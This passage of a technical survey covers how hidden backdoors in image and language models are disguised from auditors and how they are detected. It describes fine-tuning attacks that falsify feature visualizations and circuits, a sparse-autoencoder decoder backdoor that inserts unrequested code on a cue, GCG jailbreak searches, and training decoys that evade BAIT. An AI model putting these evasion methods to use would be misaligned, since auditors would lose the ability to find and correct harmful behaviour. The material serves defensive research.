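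An auditor who ran the detector on a few photographs of assault rifles would find this flaw at once, so the false picture matters more for behaviour that nobody thinks to test. The experiment also visualized the same direction that the fine-tuning had targeted. An auditor who identified the features independently might find a slightly different direction, on which the disguise could be weaker.

Gradient Slingshots is also limited to altering one chosen feature at a time, and the pictures of ten neighbouring class units in ResNet-50 stayed nearly the same. To hide a whole circuit, an evader would have to disguise many units without the side effects adding up. The evader also has to search for a workable α, although the fine-tuning itself took only about three hours for ResNet-50 and five minutes for CLIP.

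The weakest part of the disguise is probably its assumption about where the search starts. The unit should behave as before outside the tunnel, so a search that starts from a photograph, as Feature Accentuation does, may never enter the reshaped region. Bareeva and colleagues started their searches from noise. They found that the altered vision transformer also misled MACO, which fixes the wave magnitudes of the image. This was a mild test because MACO builds its images from waves, like the search the evader had prepared for.

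### Checking the picture against real images

Bareeva and colleagues propose detecting the attack with the familiar comparison between a unit's synthetic picture and the real images that activate it most. The preservation loss preserves the unit's responses to real images, so those images should still show what the unit detects, such as rifles where the synthetic picture shows a penguin.

To test this, they compared the 100 most exciting images before and after the attack. They measured overlap as the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the wolf spider unit, so roughly 91 and 72 of the original 100 images stayed on the list. No penguins appeared in the top 100 for the rifle feature. For the wolf spider unit, a Dalmatian now ranked first, perhaps because the landing zone surrounds a photograph of one,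 but it was the only Dalmatian on the list.

An auditor would not normally have the original network and so could not calculate the overlap, but the figures show that the real images remained a good guide. In some of the other networks, the attack substantially changed the top images. Bareeva and colleagues found that sampling more widely among the strongly activating images often recovered the original concept, so nine images may be too few.

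The check works only if the auditor's collection includes the kind of image that the evader wants to hide. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on labelled test data and may work less well on unfamiliar inputs. Real images can also mislead without any tampering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns of "interpretability illusions", in which a dataset's biases make a unit appear to detect something that it does not. For example, a unit that detects grass can appear to detect cows if every cow in the dataset stands on grass.

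An evader can also use fine-tuning to change which real photographs excite a unit most. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) did this to AlexNet, an older image classifier, in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*. One part of their training objective kept the network's final answers the same, and the other part depended on the attack. The "push-down" attack took the ten photographs that most excited a unit and drove its responses to them towards zero. The "push-up" attack raised responses to a set of goldfish photographs above responses to all other photographs.

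Attacking a single unit is almost trivial, because the evader can switch it off. Nanfack and colleagues therefore attacked every unit in a layer at once, which would wreck the network if the units stopped carrying information. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, push-down replaced nearly all of the top five photographs for the units shown in the paper, and accuracy fell from 56.5 to 56.2 per cent. The change carried over to photographs that the attack had not used. After push-up, one unit's top photographs changed from mostly peacocks to mostly goldfish. The first layers were much harder to alter.

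Nanfack and colleagues measured how much of each unit's behaviour survived the attack by comparing how it ranked a large set of photographs before and after. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of photographs keeps its order and 0 if only half of them do. The average was 0.97 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.65 after push-up (about 83 of every 100 pairs kept their order) and 0.53 after push-down. The attacks changed the units a good deal, but the units kept most of their behaviour even though their top images were new.

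The synthetic pictures hardly changed. One unit still had a cat-like synthetic picture, although its top photographs were mostly goldfish. An auditor who compared the two would again see a mismatch but would not know which to trust. Gradient Slingshots makes the synthetic picture false and leaves the photographs accurate, whereas after push-up the synthetic picture is the better guide to what the unit used to do. Push-up would therefore mislead an auditor who always trusted the photographs when the two disagreed.

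Nanfack and colleagues also tried to hide bias from a regulator. They took the units near the end of AlexNet that respond to people and fine-tuned the network so that the units' activations were distributed more similarly for men and women. The photographs that activated these units most became more balanced between men and women, but the network's decisions remained almost as biased as before. For example, the gap between the two groups in the share of baseball players it recognized fell only from 76.92 to 73.07 percentage points. A regulator who judged the network by its top photographs would underestimate its bias, although one with gender labels could measure the gap directly.

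### Changing both kinds of image at once

The comparison fails if an evader can make the synthetic picture and the top photographs support the same false interpretation. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, did this with an attack called ProxPulse. While Gradient Slingshots builds a route to the target, ProxPulse raises the activation of a target photograph and every image within a small distance of it. It does this by repeatedly finding the image in that neighbourhood with the weakest response and raising that response. This creates a plateau of high activation that attracts the search and puts photographs resembling the target at the top of the list.

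The attack covered every unit in a layer. On the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, it reduced the network's accuracy to 56.0 per cent and completely changed both the synthetic pictures and the top photographs. But the attack is easy to notice, because almost every unit ended up displaying the same pattern. An auditor who looked at a dozen units would wonder why a layer of a working classifier appeared to detect only one thing.

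Bareeva and colleagues raise the more basic objection that ProxPulse trains the network to keep its final answers but does nothing to preserve its internal activations. The fine-tuning may therefore have changed what a unit does, not only how it looks to an auditor. If a unit that used to detect spiders now detects Dalmatians, a picture of a Dalmatian represents it correctly and does not deceive the auditor about that unit.

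The rankings in Nanfack and colleagues' results support this objection for some layers. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Kendall's τ was 0.75, so the units had kept most of their behaviour. In the layer before it, τ was −0.28, so most pairs of photographs had swapped order. In an early layer of ResNet-50, τ was −0.38. Nanfack and colleagues think the low value in AlexNet probably reflects a change in what the units do.

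How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor is studying one unit, the result is accurate, but it describes the unit after it has changed. An auditor looking for a harmful behaviour in the whole model may still have missed it, since the model gives nearly the same answers as before and must be producing them in some other way. Searching all the units could still reveal the behaviour elsewhere, unless it is spread across many units that each look harmless.

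Bareeva and colleagues also ran ProxPulse on their own test, the wolf spider unit in ResNet-50. With two different settings, accuracy fell to 69.03 and 58.51 per cent, and the pictures were no closer to the Dalmatian than the original was. Gradient Slingshots did far better on both measures. But ProxPulse was designed to alter a whole layer, and this test applied it to a single unit. The unit's AUROC stayed at 1.00 under both methods, but this is weak evidence about the objection, because a class unit is part of the final answer, which ProxPulse does preserve. Units deeper inside the network would have been a better test.

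### Looking at the circuit behind a unit

An auditor can also trace which earlier parts of the network feed the suspicious unit. Nanfack and colleagues used a method that scores each small filter in the earlier layers by how much the unit's activation on real images depends on it. The method then deletes the low-scoring filters and keeps the rest as the unit's circuit. The auditor chooses how much to keep and represents each remaining unit by its synthetic picture.

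ProxPulse changed these circuits surprisingly little. For one unit that Nanfack and colleagues examined closely, at least half of the leading units in each earlier layer were the same before and after the attack, and most of them had similar pictures. When the researchers kept only 30 per cent of the weights and ran the search again, the false picture disappeared and something close to the original came back. The false picture apparently depended on connections that matter little for real images.

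This lets an auditor check a unit without having the original network or suspecting a particular concept. The auditor visualizes the unit in both the full network and a trimmed version, then compares the images. The check might work against Gradient Slingshots too, since that method is also designed to leave responses to real images unchanged. However, heavy trimming may somewhat change the image for a unit that hasn't been manipulated, so the auditor would need to know how much change is normal.

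Nanfack and colleagues then built CircuitBreaker, an attack on the circuits themselves. It trains the network so that the filters that used to score highest no longer do, while keeping the final unit's picture the same. They applied it separately to ten units in each of three layers of AlexNet. The units' responses held up about as well under moderate trimming as those of unaltered units, and the network's accuracy stayed the same. But the circuit-finding method now returned a different circuit, and both the old and new circuits looked like plausible explanations of the same unit.

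In the published version, *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2026), the correlation between the filters' scores before and after the attack drops from nearly perfect to about 0.6, so many of the original filters still rank fairly high. Nanfack and colleagues also found that the attack worked less well when they altered several circuits at once while preserving accuracy, so a large mechanism would be harder to hide than a small one.

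The objection to ProxPulse also applies to CircuitBreaker. The network may now compute the unit's response by a different route, which would make the new circuit accurate. An auditor could test this by disabling the parts of the network in the new circuit and checking whether the unit stops responding. If the unit still responds as before, the new circuit is inaccurate.

### Attacks on newer tools

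Many auditors now use sparse autoencoders instead of studying single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one recognizable concept. The rifle direction in the weapon detector is a similar kind of feature, so fine-tuning could in principle also lead the search to a false image for a sparse autoencoder's feature. Published attacks on sparse autoencoders have used other methods.

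Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged and replaced or added a single token (a word or part of a word) in a short input text. They chose the token with a gradient-guided search. In most of their tests, which used language models from the Gemma and Llama families, this manipulated the features that the autoencoder reported, while the model's own activations changed little. In one example, a single replacement doubled the overlap between the features of a text and those of an unrelated one. A user could exploit this weakness in the autoencoder to evade a monitor, but it doesn't help a developer make a harmful model pass an audit of its weights.

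A related weakness affects explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that led to a model's answer. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that an attacker can steer these maps for CLIP without changing its predictions.

Someone can also tamper with the autoencoder itself. Its encoder turns an activation into features, and its decoder turns the features back into an activation. Some users insert the autoencoder into the running model so that they can strengthen or weaken a feature and watch the effect. The model then continues from the decoder's output. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that fine-tunes only the decoder. With the altered autoencoder in place, three unmodified language models inserted an unrequested line into the programs they wrote. In another version of the attack, they did so only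 when the prompt contained a cue, such as a particular year.

For any activation, the altered autoencoder reports the same features as the original, so an auditor who reads only the features sees nothing wrong. The attack adds a new behaviour rather than hiding one the model already had, and that behaviour depends on the decoder's output entering the model. An auditor who downloaded the autoencoder from someone else can therefore look for the behaviour by running the same prompts with and without the autoencoder inserted. If a cue triggers the behaviour, the results will differ only if one of the prompts contains that cue.

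## How trigger inversion finds planted backdoors in classifiers

Feature visualization examines a network one unit at a time, so an evader can focus on disguising a few units. Trigger inversion uses the network's outputs, so an auditor doesn't need to know which units are involved in the backdoor.

Trigger inversion began with Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, tries a new backdoor against it.

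### The smallest change that reaches each class

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Moving every image into a single class's region normally takes a large change, but a backdoor creates a shortcut. In Gu and colleagues' street sign classifier, adding the sticker is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the sticker. The other classes still need much larger changes.

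To measure these changes, the method describes a trigger by two things, a pattern of colours Δ and a mask m. The mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays as it was. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and values in between mix the two. For each class t, the search then looks for the m and Δ that minimize

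loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

averaged over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the network f assigns the altered images to class t. The second adds up all the values in the mask, which gives roughly the number of pixels replaced. The constant λ sets how heavily size counts. If it is too low, the search can cover the whole image, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until it no longer changes the answer.

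The search uses the gradient to adjust the mask and pattern, much as feature visualization uses it to adjust pixels. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* takes up to 300 steps per class, adds a small penalty for ragged masks and stops early once the network is 99 per cent confident in the target class.

The auditor ends up with one mask per class and has to decide whether any is suspiciously small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the usual calculation:

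anomaly index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation.

Suppose a classifier has five classes, and their masks cover 20, 70, 80, 85 and 100 pixels. The median is 80, and the distances from it are 60, 10, 0, 5 and 20, so the MAD is 10. The index for the 20-pixel mask is 60 / 14.8, or about 4. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) gives the rule that an index above 2 means, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model has a backdoor. The auditor would flag the class with the 20-pixel mask and treat that mask and its pattern as a reconstruction of the trigger.

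That confidence is overstated for a classifier with many classes. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a bell curve, about one class in 44 would fall this far below the median by chance. A clean classifier with 100 classes would then usually have at least one such class.

### Backdoors that break the assumptions

A backdoor can pass this test if its trigger is large enough. If the trigger in the example covered 60 pixels instead of 20, the index would be 1.3, and the auditor would call the model clean. The test also works only if most classes are free of backdoors. With three infected classes out of five, the masks might cover 18, 20, 22, 85 and 100 pixels. The median is then 22 and the index is 0.7, so the small masks look normal. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers will avoid infecting so many classes because every extra backdoor adds to the risk of discovery.

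Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on every image. An attacker can restrict it to one source class, so that the sticker affects only stop signs. A search that averages over all the signs may miss it. Searching each pair of source and target classes separately would solve this, but a classifier with 100 classes would require 9,900 searches.

A trigger can be a visual style, such as a colour filter over the whole photograph, rather than a pattern stamped on the image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that inversion methods of this kind look for a fixed pattern in the pixels and so miss style triggers. The paper's own method also constrains the network's internal features during the search. According to Reese and colleagues, it reached a detection accuracy of 93 per cent across several datasets and types of attack.

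The search can also fail on triggers that fit every assumption. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that Neural Cleanse sometimes gets stuck at a poor solution and misses the ordinary patches it was designed to find. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* found Neural Cleanse unstable when the trigger's size, shape or pattern changed.

### Results from TrojAI

The TrojAI competition tested later versions of this search on hidden models. NIST, the US standards agency, kept the models and ran each team's software on machines without internet access, so that no team could inspect a model by hand. A second hidden set showed whether teams had used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the first set.

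In the early rounds, the models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background. The evaluators later added textured polygons, triggers that worked only in a certain place or colour, and filters applied to the whole image. Other rounds used object detection models, which draw a labelled box around each object in a scene.

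Reese and colleagues list these AUROC scores for trigger inversion by teams from Purdue University, the research institute SRI and Indiana University:

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
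| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

The best detectors score well, but results vary widely between teams. In August 2020, Indiana's detector scored 0.71 on models where Purdue's scored 0.91. By February 2021 the gap between the best and worst teams had grown, with the best scoring 0.93 and the worst 0.61. The teams tested identical models, so the difference came from how each team searched for triggers and how it scored what it found. When trigger inversion finds nothing, the result is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how well that detector performs on similar models.

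One difficulty is deciding which classes to search. In one TrojAI model, the trigger for the true target class stayed larger than those for many other classes until the fifth stage of the search. An auditor who stopped sooner would have suspected the wrong class or none. Purdue's K-Arm method concentrates on classes whose triggers are already small or are shrinking quickly, and occasionally picks others at random in case the true target's trigger shrinks slowly at first. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with methods that search every class fully.

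Speed mattered even more for object detection, because the search must also consider many possible bounding boxes. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse averaged 50 hours per model, but the contest allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early. Across 594 models, it detected backdoors with an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification.

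Some of the other scores that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion are weak evidence of how well searching for triggers works. SRI has perfect scores on agents that move through simulated environments, but the detector it describes for those agents measures how strongly each part of an agent's observation affects its choices and never reconstructs a trigger. In the September 2022 image round, teams typically caught the filter triggers by other means and used trigger inversion mainly for polygons. On models that monitor network traffic, SRI's score was only 0.71.

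Reese and colleagues acknowledge that trigger inversion depends on a small, consistent trigger and requires a lot of computation and careful tuning. It also works less well when several triggers lead to the same class. For example, if a red square works only on stop signs and a blue square only on yield signs, the smallest pattern that works on both must contain both squares. An auditor may also recover a trigger that looks like an ordinary part of the data and see nothing wrong.

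All these scores come from the easy case, in which the backdoors were generally not trained to defeat the detectors. The evaluators did make triggers more varied and harder to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues say that many early rounds used simple attacks, and they leave triggers that adapt to a defence for future research. An attacker who knows about the search can, for instance, shape the model's gradients so that they lead the search away from the trigger.

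### Clean models that seem to have backdoors

A search can also find a trigger that nobody planted. A classifier may learn a shortcut from accidental patterns in its training data, and an attacker could exploit the shortcut like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. Their example is a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs and has learned that schools have football pitches. An army that knew this could hide a military base by building a pitch on it, because the model might then label the base as a school.

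Other false triggers are pictures of the target class, and a model that predicts that class when one is pasted into an image is working properly. In a clean model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a "trigger" for the airplane class that looked like an airplane. *Pick your Poison* reports that reconstructed triggers of this sort can work almost every time even when nobody has tampered with the class.

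The TrojAI evaluators took each team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors falsely judged to be backdoored. There were 7 of 50 in the first image round and 8 of 72 in the first object detection round, but only 1 of 108 in the image round of September 2022. Some of these detectors did not search for triggers. In several rounds, the misjudged models had received more adversarial training than other clean models, but the evaluators did not establish why.

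The final report is inconsistent about the effect of natural trojans. Its concluding chapter says that they often led to false positives, but its write-up of an experiment on the September 2022 round concludes that they did not distort the results. In that experiment, the evaluators optimized patches of several sizes to fool both clean and backdoored models. Some of the patches for backdoored models recovered the planted trigger, including one that had the same effect as a filter trigger but looked different.

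Excluding those rediscoveries, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. Small patches on the sign, which most resembled the planted polygons, never worked more than 80 per cent of the time, while the planted triggers worked nearly every time. A detector could therefore use the attack success rate to distinguish planted triggers from these patches. Large patches usually worked on both clean and backdoored models, so a search that accepts large triggers will find one in almost any model.

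The experiment is weak evidence about the other rounds, because the September 2022 round had the fewest widely misjudged clean models. The attack success rate is also less helpful in object detection. Clean detectors often have patches that work more than half the time, and the triggers that ODSCAN recovers from backdoored models may work only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. ODSCAN therefore also checks how confident the model is about individual bounding boxes.

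Purdue's Ex-Ray method tries to filter out natural triggers by comparing them with the real differences between two classes. Suppose a face classifier tells Alex and Brian apart only by their noses. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of internal units whose activations can be swapped between photographs of Alex and Brian to swap the model's answers. Here, those units respond to noses. Ex-Ray then repeats the search on photographs of Alex with and without the recovered trigger. If it finds largely the same units, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding this filter improved Neural Cleanse's overall accuracy by 25 per cent.

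An attacker might be able to exploit the filter, since a planted trigger that imitates Brian's nose could pass as natural. False alarms also help attackers, because an auditor who keeps flagging clean models will probably demand stronger evidence before rejecting one, and weaker backdoors will then get through.

### Detectors fitted to a single round

TrojAI's evaluators also checked whether a detector that did well in one round would work on models from another. They took detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran each on the models from the other two. The comparison covered every kind of detector, including those based on weight analysis.

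Many detectors did not transfer well between rounds, although all three rounds involved image classification. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. A team that included Purdue and Rutgers improved over time. None of its December detectors worked well on the February models, but some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

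The same team's February submissions show how a detector can fit its examples too closely. After a poor first attempt, three versions scored very well on the labelled models the team was given but poorly on the hidden ones. The next version did worse on the labelled models but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to meet the round's target. Scores on the second hidden set were similar, so the evaluators found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test models.

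Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to other details, such as a model's accuracy, its trigger's characteristics, the learning rate, and the number of passes through the training data. In a real audit, the developer controls most of these and may not disclose them. A dishonest developer could evade a detector by choosing unusual settings, without knowing how the detector works.

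### Whether people can recognize a recovered trigger

A suspicion score can alert an auditor that something may be wrong. A recovered trigger could also show what is wrong, but only if someone can recognize it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can recognize recovered triggers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, by planting 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50. Four were triggered by a small patch, four by a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four by an everyday object. For example, the network tended to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada.

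One study tested nine ways of producing images that might reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best images for each backdoor and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No method averaged above 50 per cent, and none succeeded on style triggers. TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, was among the worst. The best methods produced patches with an image generator or chose them from real photographs.

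The study also used feature visualization on the ten internal units that most strongly raised the score of a backdoor's target class. This was less helpful than visualizing the target class itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks usually recognize a trigger through several units together, and that individual units often show features unrelated to it. An auditor who examines units one at a time could therefore miss a backdoor even if nobody had tried to hide it.

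A contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, invited others to do better on the same network, using the 12 known backdoors and four more with secret triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry called FEUD. It first searches for a patch that makes the network predict the target class, penalizing patches that look like that class. CLIP then helps describe the patch in words, and an image generator uses the patch and the description to make a more realistic picture.

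Reese and colleagues give the results for each known trigger:

| Trigger | Kind | How often the backdoor works (%) | Participants who recognized the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | 95.8 | 82 |
| Clownfish | Patch | 93.3 | 92 |
| Green star | Patch | 98.0 | 45 |
| Strawberry | Patch | 92.0 | 17 |
| Jaguar | Style | 98.1 | 13 |
| Elephant skin | Style | 100.0 | 5 |
| Jellybeans | Style | 96.0 | 27 |
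| Wood grain | Style | 82.0 | 5 |
| Fork | Object | 30.8 | 85 |
| Apple | Object | 38.7 | 3 |
| Sandwich | Object | 37.2 | 88 |
| Doughnut | Object | 42.8 | 76 |

The average recognition rate is 45 per cent, the second highest among the entries. For the four style triggers it is 12.5 per cent, the same as guessing. The kind of trigger affected recognition far more than how reliably the backdoor worked. Almost nobody recognized the elephant skin trigger, though its backdoor worked every time, while most people recognized the fork trigger, whose backdoor worked less than a third of the time.

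Some of the pictures must have steered participants towards wrong answers, because only 3 per cent identified the apple. FEUD described the elephant skin trigger as a plate of food with bananas, perhaps because the target class was ice cream and the search had drifted towards food. The image generator may add to this problem, since it can turn a vague patch into a realistic picture of the wrong thing.

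An auditor would have a harder task than these participants, who chose from eight options that included the right answer. The contestants also knew the 12 triggers when they prepared their images. None of the backdoors was designed to resist a search, and Casper and colleagues warn that planted backdoors may be much easier to find than real faults, because planted backdoors tend to create a strong link between the trigger and the classifier's answer.

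The four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) were a fairer test because contestants had to name them without a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four, and FEUD named three. Four entries named the chair, although that backdoor worked only 17.6 per cent of the time.

Both entries that named all four compared the suspect network with a clean one, which an auditor may not have. TextCAVs worked without searching for images. It measured how strongly each of a long list of concepts pushed the network towards the target class, then looked for concepts that affected the suspect network more than they affected an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The other entry, RFLA-Gen2, trained an image generator to produce patches and used differences between the two networks' outputs to help choose among them. Casper and colleagues report that RFLA-Gen2 also set a new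 record on the 12 known triggers.

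## Searching for hidden triggers in language models

Trigger inversion works on images because the search can change every pixel by a tiny amount and follow the gradient. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, so the search can only swap one token for another. Each swap is a large step, so the gradient at "cat" is a poor guide to what will happen when "committee" replaces it.

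### Why text is harder to search than pixels

The number of possible triggers grows exponentially with their length. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion triggers of three tokens. A fourth token multiplies that number by 150,000.

The auditor doesn't know the target either. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, which is practical for a classifier with ten classes, but a backdoor in a chatbot can produce any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a seven-token slogan planted in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are about 3 × 10³¹ (32,000⁷) possible slogans of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

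Even an auditor who knew the target would face a hard search. For a trigger b, a set of prompts xᵢ and a target made of the tokens a₁ to aₘ, the search has to minimize

L(b) = − Σᵢ Σₜ log P(aₜ | xᵢ + b, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

P is the probability that the model gives to each target token after the prompt, the trigger and the earlier part of the target. The loss is low only if the trigger makes the model produce every token of the target, in order, on every prompt. A swap that makes the fifth token more likely may make the first less likely, and if the first token is wrong, the rest of the answer usually differs from the target too.

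### Swapping one token at a time

The best-known search of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then tests them by running the model.

An auditor looking for a ten-token trigger might start with ten exclamation marks. For each position, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if another token from the vocabulary stood there. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 320,000 possible swaps. GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss for each position, picks 512 single swaps at random from this shortlist, and runs the model on each resulting string to measure its true loss. The string with the lowest loss becomes the new starting point, and a typical run repeats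 this cycle several hundred times.

Input optimization often produces gibberish strings, and these can force a chosen output even from a model with no backdoor. Zou and colleagues designed GCG, one such method, to find strings that make safety-trained chatbots answer harmful requests, and nobody had planted backdoors in those chatbots. A string that forces a suspicious output is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

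The same kind of search can visualize a unit. In *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024), Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar look for text that strongly activates a chosen unit but still reads like language. Their score is the unit's activation minus a penalty for tokens to which the model assigns low probability given the preceding ones. The search keeps several texts, each with a different weight on the penalty, so the results range from readable sentences with moderate activations to gibberish with high ones. The penalty has the same drawback as the constraints on images. Several published backdoors use meaningless fragments such as "cf" as triggers, and a search that favours fluent text is poorly suited to finding them.

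An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has to search for the trigger and the target together. Shen and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model in which they had planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". They adapted GCG and three similar methods to look for any string that made the model answer different prompts in the same way, fixing one more token of the answer after every 100 steps. The loss fluctuated, especially when a new token was fixed. After 1,000 steps, all four searches had settled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave 0.1.

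### Looking for the output instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, reconstructs the target instead of the trigger. It relies on the fact that a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so training the model to produce a planted sentence after the trigger also teaches it to continue the sentence once it has begun.

Suppose a backdoor is meant to make a model answer "Click [malicious link] for more information". The auditor takes 20 ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger and forces each answer to begin with "Click". A clean model continues differently each time, perhaps writing about a national park for one prompt and a simple meal for another. The backdoored model tends to continue with the same link every time.

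The auditor doesn't know that the first token is "Click", but can try every token in the vocabulary. That means testing 32,000 starting tokens instead of 32,000⁷ complete sentences. For each starting token, BAIT builds the most probable continuation across the 20 prompts and calculates a Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens in that continuation. If the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9, BAIT flags the model.

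Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability, and one wrong token can spoil the rest of the reconstruction. One model had a planted sentence that began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Following "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. When several candidates have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore also checks the token that would come next. "Kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while no token after "We are" exceeded 0.17, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the sentence.

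Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on these probabilities. Let α be the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present. For a vocabulary of realistic size, the bound on the t-th token of a target with m tokens comes to roughly

α^((t+1)/m)

If α is 0.8 and the target has ten tokens, even the last token should have a probability of about 0.78 without the trigger. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the target appears nowhere in the clean training data, and measured probabilities sometimes fall below the bound.

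Reese and colleagues tested BAIT on 122 open language models and three OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned. On the open models, about half of which had backdoors, BAIT's mean AUROC was 0.98, against 0.61 for GCG and four other trigger searches. BAIT also flagged all three OpenAI models and recovered two of the planted answers exactly, although OpenAI's interface revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

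The other searches failed partly because they flagged almost every model. On one group of 30 models, half of them clean, GCG flagged all 30. But these searches had to find both the trigger and the target without a hint about either, so the score of 0.61 does not measure how well GCG would do for an auditor who already suspected a particular output.

BAIT shows what a backdoored model would output when triggered, but not what the trigger is. It also requires the output to be roughly the same each time. If the trigger makes a model write a different insecure program each time, BAIT has no single output to reconstruct.

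An evader can also train against the side effect. Shen and colleagues added training examples in which pieces of the target appeared out of order in ordinary answers, so that the model no longer learned to finish the target sentence once it had begun. When they altered 40 per cent of the training data, half with the backdoor and half with these decoys, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the backdoor still worked 91 per cent of the time. But the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and it produced the planted answer on 9 per cent of prompts without the trigger.

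Whether this evasion works depends on the auditor's threshold. Even the most heavily disguised model had a Q-score of 0.76, while the clean model in the same experiment had 0.35, so a threshold of 0.7 would have caught the disguised model. But a lower threshold could cause more false alarms, and BAIT had already flagged at least one clean model at 0.9.

### Perfect scores in the TrojAI contest

TrojAI's contestants had done well on text before chatbots arrived. Five rounds in 2021 and early 2022 used models for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or answering questions about a passage. In these rounds, Purdue's trigger inversion scored AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, and Indiana's scored 0.75 to 0.95. Most of the models had a small set of possible outputs, so the contestants had few targets to try.

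In the language-model round of April 2024, BAIT and a detector from SRI both scored a perfect 1.00. The evaluators later issued a revised set of models, and BAIT scored 1.00 on its first attempt, without any adjustment. Yet Reese and colleagues conclude in the same report that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

Both statements can be true, because they concern different backdoors. The models in the round were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and each backdoor linked one fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words to another. BAIT was built for this kind of backdoor. The report's verdict is about triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which no fixed string of tokens captures.

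Model size is probably a smaller problem for BAIT than subtler backdoors. Shen and colleagues also ran it on 20 larger models, most with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and it separated the clean models from the backdoored ones perfectly. Each scan took about 50 to 95 minutes. These backdoors also had fixed targets, and there were only five models of each design, so the test shows that BAIT can handle larger networks but doesn't show that it can detect subtler backdoors.

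The perfect scores also depended on reliable backdoors. The detectors were also run on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, which NIST had trained but left out of the round because they missed its 95 per cent mark. On these, the worst detector did about as well as guessing. The evaluators ran only the best detector from each team because scanning language models takes so long.

BAIT's lower bound suggests one reason a weaker backdoor could be harder to find. If α falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the bound on the probability of the last of ten tokens falls from 0.78 to about 0.27. Then another token may well be more probable, and the reconstruction may go wrong.

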